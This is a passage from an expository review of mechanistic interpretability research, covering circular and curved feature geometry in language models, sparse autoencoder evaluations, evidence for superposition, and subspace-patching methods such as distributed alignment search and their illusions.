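Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B instead uses ordinary addition to answer questions about months. For "six months after August" it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. The addition happens in layer 18 at the last token of the prompt, but the researchers found a circle for the answer at that token only in layers 22 to 25. When they patched a subspace from the prompt "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Patching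 in the other direction produced 14, or sometimes 114, and never a month. The model uses the same 28 neurons in layer 18 for month questions and ordinary addition, and switching them off cut its accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 percent. These results are compatible with those of Engels and colleagues if the circle identifies the starting month and the addition takes place elsewhere.

Points between two days on the weekday circle may not mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved the activation slightly toward Sunday and "very late" moved it toward Tuesday, which suggested that the circle represents continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6 degrees, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time,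 such as "notably dusty", moved it about as far. Steering the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted train departure time by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large change in a direction outside the circle's plane shifted it by one to two hours.

When Gupta and colleagues steered around the circle in an early layer, the output changed little near each day and rapidly between days, as if there were seven separate states. This pattern is weaker evidence because it partly reflects the output scores for the names of the days. In ordinary web text, the preceding words shifted the representations of all seven days together and left their order and orientation largely unchanged.

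### A curve for the length of a line

Points between named values matter more for a quantity such as length. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens without their character counts, so it must calculate the length of the current line, compare it with earlier lines and determine whether the next word will fit. In their main example, the line is 42 characters long, the limit is 50 and the next word, "aluminum.", needs ten characters including the space.

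The researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the activations for each character count after layer 2. The 150 averages lay along a twisting curve, and six principal components captured 95 percent of their variance. Ten learned features covered overlapping stretches of the curve, with wider stretches at higher counts. For example, one feature was active at about 35 to 55 characters and another at about 45 to 65.

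Ablating this subspace had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. In the "aluminum" example, the researchers also subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for a different count. Making this change within the six dimensions was enough to alter whether the model broke the line.

Although a linear probe could predict the character count with an R² of 0.985, 150 counts placed on a straight line would be either very close together or spread over a huge range of lengths. Giving every count its own dimension would separate them, but would take 150 dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues see a curve through several dimensions as a compromise, since it can keep neighbors distinguishable without making any vector very long. To illustrate this, they took 150 vectors around a circle, each similar only to its neighbors, and computed the best five-dimensional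 approximation, which was a rippled curve. A point's similarity to others fell below zero a short way along the curve and then rose again, as it did for the character counts in the model.

The curve also makes it possible to compare the count with the line width. An attention head takes the dot product of a vector computed at the current token with vectors computed at earlier ones, and draws most information from the positions with the highest results. The token for the previous line break carries the width of that line, on a curve of its own. The head's weights rotate one curve relative to the other. In a simplified version with two dimensions, the count i is a point at angle ci and the width k a point at angle ck, for some constant c. Rotating the first point by cr gives the dot product

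cos(c(k − i − r)).

The dot product is highest when r characters remain (k − i = r), whatever the width of the line. If count and width were numbers along a single direction, the dot product would be proportional to i × k, which keeps growing and has no peak near the end of the line.

The model has several such heads, each with a different r. One of them responds almost identically to 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the summed outputs of three heads separate all the remaining character counts along a curve in two dimensions. In the model's late layers, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word occupy nearly orthogonal subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary ranked a place that needed a line break above one that didn't in 91 percent of comparisons.

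Some heads of this kind also respond to "@@", which marks positions in code diffs. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt drew their attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction.

### Where the directions lie

These shapes raise the objection that superposition is an incomplete description of a model's activations because it leaves out how related features are arranged. If a list described every feature in a model, recorded when each was active and stated that all their directions were nearly orthogonal, someone rebuilding the activation space from it could still put each direction almost anywhere. The list would not place Tuesday between Monday and Wednesday, or 42 characters next to 43. Later layers depend on these positions, as the interventions on the starting day and the character count showed. Adding every pairwise overlap to the list would determine the arrangement,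 apart from a rotation of the whole space, but would not explain why related features overlap as they do.

One reply is that the overlaps come from the text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, worked this out for word embedding models, which give each word a single vector and learn only from how often pairs of words appear near each other. The vectors approximate a table whose entry for words i and j is roughly

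log( P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) ),

where P(i, j) is the probability that the two words occur together, and P(i) and P(j) are their separate probabilities. The entry is positive for words that occur together more often than chance would predict.

If the entry for two months depends only on how far apart they are, each row of the table is the previous row shifted by one place. The principal components of any such table are sine and cosine waves. The slowest pair of waves places month x at (cos 2πx/12, sin 2πx/12), up to scale, so the months lie on a circle. Faster waves with smaller amplitudes add ripples. Historical years don't wrap around, so the same reasoning gives an open, rippled curve. Karkada and colleagues found both shapes in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of a large language model.

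Real text fits the assumption fairly well. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) replaced each month pair's entry with the average for all pairs the same distance apart, and these averages still explained 87 percent of the variance. The predicted positions of the months had an average cosine of 0.96 with the measured ones, compared with 0.35 when the labels were shuffled. They also extended the theory to other symmetries, including those of musical chords. For the 24 major and minor chords in Bach's chorales, the average cosine was 0.98.

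The circle does not depend on the months appearing together. When Karkada and colleagues erased all the month-to-month entries from the table, 1,000-dimensional vectors still placed the months in a circle in the right order. Other words also contain seasonal information, since "ski" goes with December and "beach" with August. A handful of highly seasonal words was enough to restore the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. A month's position therefore reflects its relations to many words across the vocabulary.

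The proofs apply to word embedding models, in which a word has the same vector in every sentence. A language model's activations also depend on context. For instance, if the prompt shows that "May" means the month, its position among the months becomes clearer in later layers.

Co-occurrence does not explain every shape. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to give the compass direction from one American city to another, using data in which no cities were correlated. The network still arranged the cities as a map, because the task required their coordinates. Keeping only the coordinate directions lowered its accuracy from 98 to 93 percent, while removing them lowered it to 22 percent. The line-length curve looks more like this case, since a line has only one length at any given token, so two character counts can never be active together.

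The months and line lengths nevertheless involve closely related mathematics. The five-dimensional approximation by Gurnee and colleagues also starts from a table whose rows are shifted copies of each other and keeps only the table's largest components. The table for the months comes from the text, while the one for line lengths reflects the need to tell nearby counts apart. In both cases, fitting many related features into few dimensions produces a smooth, low-dimensional shape.

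A circle or a plane found in a model's activations may therefore be a by-product of packing related features together, whether or not a given task uses it. Ablating it would also damage some features more than others. Removing the plane of the months from the Wikipedia network, for example, would remove much more of the representations of "Christmas" and "summer" than of unrelated words. Closely related tasks are therefore a good place to test what else a subspace carries, because the damage is likely to be greatest there.

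## Evidence for packed features in trained models

The circle of months and the curve of line lengths come from trained language models, but each involves at most 150 values of one quantity. They don't show whether a layer holds more features than it has dimensions, which would require finding and counting the layer's features.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The usual tool for this is the sparse autoencoder. Researchers record many millions of activations from one layer and train the autoencoder to rebuild them. Training repeats four steps for each activation x:

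1. The encoder gives every latent a score, which is the dot product of x with the latent's encoder vector, plus a bias.
2. A sparsity rule sets most of the scores to zero. A ReLU removes the negative ones, TopK keeps only the k highest, and JumpReLU keeps those above a learned threshold.
3. The decoder multiplies each remaining score zᵢ by the latent's decoder vector dᵢ and adds up the results. This gives the reconstruction x̂ = Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ + c, where c is a learned constant.
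4. The loss measures the squared error |x − x̂|². Versions with a plain ReLU add a penalty, λ Σᵢ zᵢ, to keep the scores few and small. Training then adjusts the vectors and biases to lower the loss.

Suppose two latents use the earlier directions for French, u = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and for recipes, v = (0, 0.6, 0.8), as both encoder and decoder vectors. A French text that is not a recipe has the activation 3u = (1.8, 2.4, 0). The encoder scores are 3 for French and 1.44 for recipes, and the recipe score is entirely due to interference. A JumpReLU threshold of 2 sets the recipe score to zero, so the decoder returns exactly 3u. In the version with the penalty, when only the French latent is active with value z, the loss is (3 − z)² + λz. This is lowest at z = 3 − λ/2, so the reconstruction is too short by λ/2.

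In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders of typical size on Google's Gemma 2 2B. The model's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and the autoencoders have 73,728 latents, with about 160 active at a time in the main comparison. Experimenters choose the number of latents before training, so a large number is not evidence that the model has more features than dimensions.

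An accurate reconstruction from few latents shows that the activations are close to sparse sums of a fixed set of directions, as packing predicts. But the loss doesn't measure how later layers use an activation, so the model may not use those directions. Activations with a different structure could also be reconstructed well, for example if they fell into tight clusters and each cluster had its own latent. Latents with a recognizable meaning aren't conclusive evidence either. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which random directions had coherent sets of top-scoring examples about as often as trained neurons did.

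### Grades of evidence

Shi and colleagues distinguish six claims that a result can support. Here they are for the feature "this text is French":

| Grade | Claim |
|---|---|
| 1. Representation | Some decoder predicts the feature better with the activations than without them |
| 2. Accessibility | A decoder of a stated type recovers the feature to a stated accuracy |
| 3. Identification | The method has found the model's own direction for the feature, apart from sign and scale |
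| 4. Substitution | The model behaves the same when the method's reconstruction replaces the activations |
| 5. Causal use | Changing the feature changes the output by the claimed route |
| 6. Faithful explanation | The account correctly predicts the results of new interventions |

A result can meet one grade without meeting earlier or later ones. For example, a decoder may recover a feature's values accurately even when several different sets of directions would fit the activations equally well.

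To establish packing in a layer of Gemma 2 2B, researchers would need more than 2,304 features that meet the second grade with a single decoder. The features would also need to meet the third grade, because researchers cannot measure how much the features overlap without knowing their directions.

### Latents that are active on many tokens

Latents that are active on more than 10 percent of tokens are often hard to interpret, and some researchers have added penalties to the training loss to remove them. Sun and colleagues tested whether these latents come from the training procedure or from the model.

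One experiment tested whether the training procedure causes autoencoders to develop frequently active latents. An autoencoder was trained on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, and the subspace spanned by its frequently active latents was ablated from the activations. If the training procedure were responsible, a new autoencoder trained on the remaining activations should have developed frequently active latents of its own, but it developed very few. In a control that ablated the subspace of an equal number of rarely active latents, the new autoencoder developed many more latents that were frequently active. The result was the same for autoencoders with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

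Most of the latents active on more than 30 percent of tokens came in pairs with nearly opposite vectors. A latent's score cannot be negative, so an autoencoder needs two latents to represent a direction along which activations vary both ways. Each pair takes up only one dimension, so counting latents overstates the number of independent directions.

Sun and colleagues also traced what some of these latents do. One group lies in directions that barely affect the output tokens' scores directly. However, the model rescales each activation before computing those scores, so a large component in such a direction shrinks the other components and makes the prediction less certain. When the researchers ablated one pair of these latents, the predictions became more certain, and the effect was much smaller when they held the rescaling factor fixed. This is evidence of the fifth grade because it tests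 the mechanism as well as the effect.

Other pairs seem to change their meaning from text to text. In one passage, a latent in layer 12 was active on facts about casinos, while its opposite was active on the search for a buyer. In another passage, the same two latents marked healthcare and a press conference. Steering along a latent moved the model's continuation toward the topic it had marked in that passage. A second language model judged which of the two latents each continuation matched, using examples from either the same passage or other passages. For the most responsive pairs, it found 2 to 5 percent of cases unclear with examples from the same passage and 53 to 80 percent with examples from other passages. These directions may take their meaning from the context, in which case no list with one fixed meaning per direction could describe them. Sun and colleagues could not rule out that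 each latent has a single meaning too abstract to name.

The retraining test shows that an autoencoder's frequently active latents reflect the model. It is only weak evidence for packing, because features that are active this often are the least suited to sharing dimensions. It also doesn't reach the third grade, since the latents could span the right subspace without matching the individual features in it. Sun and colleagues found an interpretation for fewer than half of the frequently active latents.

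### Autoencoders with random directions

Korznikov and colleagues first tested autoencoders on artificial data with packed features. They placed 3,200 features along random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave each autoencoder the correct number of latents and sparsity. When some features were much more frequent than others, as in real text, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71 percent of the variance. The TopK autoencoder found 43 percent of the features, while the other three found only 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most frequent. When all features were equally frequent, TopK found 99.9 percent and the other three found almost none.

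These data were probably more crowded than real activations. The earlier formula for nonlinear readout, k log(m/k), gives about 100 dimensions for 20 active features out of 3,200, and the data had no more than that. For 160 active latents out of 73,728, it gives about 980, well below the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B. Both figures ignore constants. Even so, the experiment shows that an autoencoder can explain most of the variance of packed data without finding most of the features.

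For real activations, whose true features are unknown, Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with three restricted kinds on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The first had a decoder fixed at random directions, and the second had an encoder fixed at random. The third could adjust its decoder vectors, but each had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. They chose the third restriction because, after 5 percent of the steps in ordinary training, an autoencoder already explained 80 percent of the variance, compared with 86 percent at the end, though most of its decoder vectors had hardly moved.

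The comparison used several evaluations. In the probing test, a simple classifier predicts a property, such as the language of a text, from the scores of one or five latents. In the editing test, the experimenters copy some latent scores from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts about Paris, such as the language people speak there. The table gives the results for BatchTopK, a common type of autoencoder.

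| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

In another test, a language model used a short description of a latent to predict whether a text would activate it. Its predictions scored 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the one kept near its random start. Guessing would score 0.5 on this test and on probing.

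No single handicapped autoencoder matched the trained one on every test. Korznikov and colleagues' summary figures, such as 0.69 against the trained autoencoder's 0.72 for probing, use the best handicapped version for each test. Across two models and several layers, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, but in only 21 of 30 for one-latent probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

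A cosine limit of 0.8 also leaves each vector considerable room to change. A vector of length 1 at that limit has a component of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 outside its starting direction, and that whole component could point along a real feature. By comparison, two random directions in this space overlap by only about 0.02. With a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a new component of 0.31, explained variance fell to 0.69, one-latent probing to 0.64 and editing to 0.68. The encoder could also learn when each latent should be active, which is all that the probing and description tests depend on. When the encoder was instead fixed at random, only about 30 percent of the latents scored above 0.7 on the description test.

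These objections weaken the claim that random directions do as well as learned ones. The evaluations still don't provide evidence of the third grade, because decoders that cannot have converged on the model's own directions achieved most of the score. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluations rather than of autoencoders themselves. Latents can be useful, for example as material for task vectors, without being the model's own features.

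### What autoencoders leave unexplained

Even the fully trained autoencoder in the table leaves 15 percent of the variance unexplained. If this remainder consisted of rare features that the autoencoder had no room for, larger autoencoders should steadily reduce it. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examined the remainder in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models by splitting the error vector, x − x̂, into the part that a linear function of x can predict and the part that it can't.

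The linearly predictable part of the error made up about half of the total, ranging from 15 to 72 percent across autoencoders. Reconstructions were about 10 percent too short, but this explains at most some of the predictable error. Shortening alone would make the predicted error point along the activation, and the cosine between the two was only about 0.5. Engels and colleagues concluded that autoencoders mostly fail to learn certain large subspaces.

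The nonlinear part, by contrast, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers of the Gemma models as the autoencoders grew, provided that the number of active latents stayed the same. In some other layers it shrank a little. A more thorough search for the best latent scores reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 percent but hardly changed the nonlinear part. New autoencoders trained on each part left 59 percent of the variance unexplained for the nonlinear part and 54 percent for the linear part.

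The model uses what the autoencoder misses, since adding either part of the autoencoder's error back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to the part's size. Some of the activation may therefore not be a sparse sum of fixed directions. Alternatively, the autoencoder itself may create some of the nonlinear error, because its output predicts half of that error.

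One result in the same study supports the simple picture, in which an activation is a sum of nearly orthogonal feature directions. If that is right, a linear function of the activation should predict its squared length, and it did so almost perfectly. But a model with fewer features than dimensions would give the same result.

### Testing for error correction

Another way to test for packing is to look for a side effect. Hänni and colleagues' constructions for computing with packed features need to remove interference between steps. A network that does this should respond strongly to a change along one feature's direction and weakly to a change spread in small amounts over several features, because the second looks like interference. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this prediction in six language models.

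Their test relies on activation plateaus. When experimenters rotate an early activation by a small angle, the activations in later layers barely change. Beyond a certain angle, which depends on the direction of the rotation, the change becomes large. For an activation a and a direction d of length 1 at right angles to it, the rotated activation is

a(α) = cos(α) a + sin(α) |a| d,

which has the same length as a. In the main experiment, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated the activation after layer 2 of Gemma 2 9B at the last token of short web texts. They measured how far the activation moved in the second-to-last layer and recorded the angle at which this distance crossed a threshold.

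They did this for pairs of directions and for mixtures of the two, d = cos(φ) d₁ + sin(φ) d₂. Let s₁ and s₂ be the sines of the threshold angles for the pure directions and s the sine for a mixture. They then fitted the exponent p in

(s cos φ / s₁)ᵖ + (s sin φ / s₂)ᵖ = 1.

If p is 2, only the overall size of the change matters, once each direction is scaled by the model's sensitivity to it. If p is greater than 2, a change that mixes directions has to be larger than a change along a single direction before the later layers respond.

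An exponent of 2 would be a problem for packing because the response could not single out more features than the space has dimensions. It would depend on a weighted sum of squared dot products, and any such sum can be rewritten using at most one orthogonal direction per dimension.

The experiments tested three kinds of direction that might be features. The first kind, contrast directions, were differences between the average activations for matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The second were directions found by searching for the largest effect on later layers, and the third were the most active latents of a sparse autoencoder. The controls were random directions, principal components and average differences between unrelated texts.

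| Directions | Mean exponent | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast directions | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Autoencoder latents | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| Largest-effect directions | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Differences between unrelated texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random directions | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

The differences between activations on unrelated texts are the most demanding control, because they have the same statistics as real activations and lack only a shared concept. Engels and colleagues recount an earlier case in which autoencoder errors seemed to harm a model's predictions more than random changes of the same size. The effect disappeared when experimenters compared the errors with differences between activations instead.

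For contrast directions, the mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across models, layers and ways of measuring the response. It fell steadily toward 2 as the directions rotated toward random ones. In a small artificial network that denoises 4 to 16 times as many features as it has neurons, the same test gave exponents of 3 to 3.4 for the true feature directions and 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to them. The exponents in language models may therefore be low because the contrast directions only approximate the real features. The exact values from the artificial network mean little, because it differs from a language model in many ways.

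The measured effect is small. For an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions, the equation gives s = s₁ × 2^(1/2 − 1/p). With p = 2.3, the median exponent for contrast directions, the mixture has to go about 5 percent further than a pure direction. The mixture would have to go 41 percent further if the model had a completely separate threshold for each feature.

An exponent above 2 can also arise without packing. Thirty-three orthogonal features with separate thresholds would produce one, and the experiment used 33 contrast directions. The test used the most active autoencoder latents in the sample, so it largely missed the rare features that packing mainly concerns. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim add that plateaus might reflect some other learned robustness, such as a tendency to pull unusual activations back toward familiar ones. In preliminary work, they searched for directions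 with the highest exponents and found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

The result shows that these models respond differently to changes along some meaningful directions than to changes along mixtures of them. This is consistent with error correction and would be hard to explain if the models responded only to the size of a change.

### Loss and model width

As language models grow, their loss in predicting text falls in a regular way. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, proposed that packing is part of the reason. They used a close variant of the toy network by Elhage and colleagues, gave the features different frequencies, and controlled the amount of packing with weight decay.

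With little packing, a network with m dimensions represents roughly the m most frequent features and drops the others. Its loss is proportional to the total frequency of the dropped features, so how it falls as m grows depends on how common the rarer features are. With strong packing, the network represents all the features, and the loss comes from interference between them. The squared overlap between feature directions is about 1/m on average, so doubling m halves the loss. This scaling held for a wide range of frequency distributions, but not when a few features were far more common than the rest.

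Liu and colleagues studied four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the vector that the output layer uses to compute that token's score. The average squared overlap between these vectors fell roughly as 1/m, where m is their dimension. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as 1/m to the power 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted power of 1.

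The agreement is suggestive, but it has several possible explanations. Models with more dimensions usually also have more layers, and Liu and colleagues had to assume that the loss due to limited depth falls at a similar rate. Some theories without packing also predict a loss proportional to 1/m, but under conditions that may not apply to language models. A more direct test would change the amount of interference in a language model and check whether the loss changes as predicted.

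The vectors in the final step are clearly packed, since they represent more than 50,000 tokens in a few thousand dimensions. This is an easy case because usually only a few tokens are likely to come next. We can't tell from it how many features the middle layers hold, and Shi and colleagues point out that Liu and colleagues did not measure those layers.

### Overlap without a shortage of room

In the middle layers, overlap between features is easier to demonstrate than packing. The 33 contrast directions in the error-correction experiment form 528 pairs. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim excluded 210 of these pairs because their cosine was 0.1 or more, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. But 33 directions can all be orthogonal in a space of a few thousand dimensions, so a shortage of dimensions alone can't explain the overlaps. Many of the excluded pairs were between directions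 for natural languages, which all came from comparisons with the same English prompts.

No one has yet shown by a convincing count that a layer of a language model has more features than dimensions. Autoencoders cannot provide this count as long as researchers choose the number of latents, opposite latents share dimensions, and the autoencoders' scores depend little on finding the right directions. A convincing count would start from several thousand named features in one layer, more than the layer has dimensions. A single decoder would have to read them all accurately on the same texts, including texts where related features are active together, and interventions would have to show that the model uses them. Until someone does this, packing in the middle layers remains a well-motivated hypothesis. The toy networks show why training would favor packing, and the results from language models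 are compatible with it, but none of those results requires more features than dimensions.

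## Locating a subspace by intervention

Researchers can look for a task subspace without first listing all the features in a layer. They guess which intermediate result the model computes on the way to its answer, then try to change only that result inside the model.

### Distributed alignment search

The best-known method of this kind is distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. One of their tasks presents two pairs of objects. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, and "false" otherwise. An obvious algorithm decides whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. "The first pair matches" is a causal variable in this algorithm, meaning an intermediate value that affects the output. The method searches for a subspace that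 holds it:

1. Choose a causal variable, a layer and a number of dimensions, k.
2. Run the network on two inputs, a base and a source.
3. Replace the part of the base activation inside a k-dimensional subspace with the same part of the source activation, and let the network finish its run. If P is the projection onto the subspace, the new activation is a(base) + P(a(source) − a(base)).
4. Compare the output with what the algorithm gives when the chosen variable has its source value and everything else comes from the base.
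5. Adjust the subspace to make the two outputs agree more often, and repeat over many pairs of inputs. The network's own weights stay fixed.

Suppose the base is (A, A, B, C) and the source is (D, E, F, F). Each contains one matching pair, so the answer to both is "false". If the first pair's result in the base is replaced with the one from the source, neither pair matches and the answer should be "true". A swap that copied the source's answer would give "false" and fail. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that give the algorithm's answer.

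In step 5, the method learns a rotation of the activation space and takes k of the rotated coordinates as the subspace. Geiger and colleagues show why the rotation is necessary with a two-neuron network that computes AND. Its neurons are h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂, and it outputs "true" when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. The base input (0, 1) gives the activation (−0.34, 0.94), and the source input (1, 1) gives (0.60, 1.28). Taking x₁ from the source should change the output from "false" to "true". Replacing only the first neuron's value with the source's gives (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54, so the output stays "false". Replacing the component along (0.94, 0.34), the direction that encodes x₁, gives (0.60, 1.28) and the correct output.

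On the task with two pairs, a network with 16 neurons per layer scored 1.00 in its first layer when each of the two variables had eight dimensions, and 0.88 when each had one. The best groups of whole neurons found by brute-force search scored 0.60, while guessing would score 0.50. These are scores on the pairs used to fit the rotation.

A perfect score doesn't establish what the subspace contains. In a second experiment, a version of the language model BERT judged whether one sentence follows from another when they differ by only one word, such as "taxi" in one and "car" in the other. A 256-dimensional subspace scored 1.00 for the variable "the first word entails the second". But a further rotation split this subspace into parts that carried the identities of the two words, with a score of 0.98. The subspace therefore held the words, and later layers could work out the relation from them.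 The same test on the pairs network scored 0.51, so that network's subspace did hold the result of the comparison.

The experimenter also has to choose k. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a variant, Boundless DAS, that learns the size of the subspace along with the rotation.

### Partitioning the space without a hypothesis

Distributed alignment search can only find variables that a researcher has already thought of. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2026) divides the whole activation space into orthogonal subspaces without naming any variable. Its method, neighbor distance minimization, relies on many features being mutually exclusive. For example, if the subject of a sentence is Alice, it isn't Bob. Since only one feature in such a group is active at a time, a model can pack the group into one subspace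 with little interference and keep that subspace orthogonal to those of other groups.

Suppose a plane holds three feature directions, only one of which is active at a time, and a line perpendicular to the plane holds two more. Activations projected onto the plane all fall on three rays, so each has a close neighbor. If they are projected onto a plane that mixes the two groups, they spread out, so their nearest neighbors are farther away. The method therefore learns the rotation that minimizes the average nearest-neighbor distance within each subspace. It starts with small subspaces of equal size and merges two of them when an activation's position in one still gives a lot of information about its position in the other.

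In a toy network with 12 dimensions and 40 features in two exclusive groups, the method recovered the two six-dimensional subspaces almost perfectly from the activations alone. With several hundred features, the result was close but not exact.

Huang and Hahn tested their method on GPT-2 Small using five pieces of information that earlier studies had located, such as the identity of the previous token. They patched one subspace at a time and measured how unevenly the effects were distributed, on a scale from 0 (the same effect in every subspace) to nearly 1 (the whole effect in one subspace). Their subspaces averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for subspaces built from groups of autoencoder latents and 0.21 for a random partition. They consider anything above 0.6 satisfactory. The autoencoder groups did better on two of the five tests before scores were adjusted for the size and variance of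 the subspaces. Huang and Hahn had also used these tests to choose their method's settings.

They then gave Qwen2.5-1.5B texts that contradict facts stored in the model, such as "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature", and asked it to complete the same sentence about Planck. Its completion matched the text about 60 percent of the time. Patching a 256-dimensional subspace from a prompt about an invented person, about whom the model has no stored facts, raised this to 100 percent. Patching the same subspace from a prompt that disrupted only the copying from the text had no effect. A separate 64-dimensional subspace was important for the copying.

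The method finds variables without anyone having to guess them first, but researchers still need patching to discover what those variables do. The method is also too coarse for the smallest task subspaces, because the search in language models started from subspaces of at least 32 dimensions. Subspaces usually encoded the same kind of information in every text, but the meaning of some varied with the context.

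### What an ablation does to other features

The earlier estimate that ablating a plane in 4,096 dimensions does little harm to most other features comes from a calculation about random directions. The squared coordinates of a random unit vector in d dimensions add up to 1, so by symmetry each is 1/d on average. If the first k axes are chosen to span the subspace, then on average k/d of the vector's squared length lies inside it.

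A random direction in 4,096 dimensions has, on average, 2/4,096 of its squared length, or about 0.05 percent, inside a given rank-2 subspace. If a feature's direction has a share q of its squared length inside the subspace, ablating the subspace reduces the feature's own contribution to its reading from s to (1 − q)s. A feature with a typical random direction would therefore keep about 99.95 percent of its strength. Even among a million random directions, the one with the largest share inside the subspace would typically lose only about 0.7 percent.

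Intervening on a larger subspace does more damage. The 256-dimensional subspace in Qwen2.5-1.5B lies in a 1,536-dimensional space, so a random direction would have, on average, a sixth of its squared length inside it.

The estimate also fails for related features, whose directions are not random with respect to each other. A feature whose cosine with some direction in the subspace is c loses at least c² of its strength, which is at least 1 percent for a cosine of 0.1 and 25 percent for 0.5. Ablation can also weaken a feature by removing constructive interference from its neighbors.

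### A patch that changes the answer by a new route

Subspace patching can succeed for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. It can occur in just two dimensions. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is 1 if a feature is present and 0 if it is absent, but has no effect on later layers, while the second coordinate determines the output but is always 0. The activation is then (1, 0) with the feature and (0, 0) without it, and the output is 0 in both cases.

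Now patch from (1, 0) into (0, 0) along the diagonal, v = (1/√2, 1/√2). The projections of the two activations onto v are 1/√2 and 0, so the patched activation is

(0, 0) + (1/√2 − 0) × (1/√2, 1/√2) = (1/2, 1/2).

Patching along the diagonal moves the second coordinate from 0 to 1/2, which changes the output. No ordinary input produces an activation like (1/2, 1/2), so this change doesn't show that the diagonal normally carries the feature to the output. Patching either coordinate alone, or the whole activation, leaves the output unchanged. The diagonal patch has an effect because it combines a disconnected direction, which varies with the feature but doesn't affect the output, with a dormant direction, which can affect the output but doesn't vary on ordinary inputs.

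A three-unit network shows how patching along a direction can imitate a real pathway. For an input x, its hidden units are (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third, which is x. Since the second unit is always 0, the third alone determines the output. Patching from the input 5 into the input 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0) changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the third unit had been set to 5.

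MLP layers in language models have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 Small, an MLP has 3,072 neurons but its output has only 768 dimensions, so changes along at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues studied sentences that first mention Mary and John and then break off at "John gave a bottle of milk to", which the model completes with "Mary". According to earlier work, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 encode whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers use this information. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them and seems to contribute little.

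The researchers used distributed alignment search to find one direction in that MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They patched each direction between prompts with the two names in opposite positions. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed, measured by the difference between the two names' scores. A value above 100 percent means that the patched model prefers the wrong name on average.

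| Patched part | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its part that affects the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its part that the main later heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Removing the disconnected part eliminated most of the MLP direction's effect, as in the two-dimensional example, but almost none of the residual-stream direction's effect. The later heads read a 192-dimensional subspace of the stream. By the k/d argument, a random direction would have a quarter of its squared length in that subspace, or half its length, while the learned direction had 91 percent of its length there.

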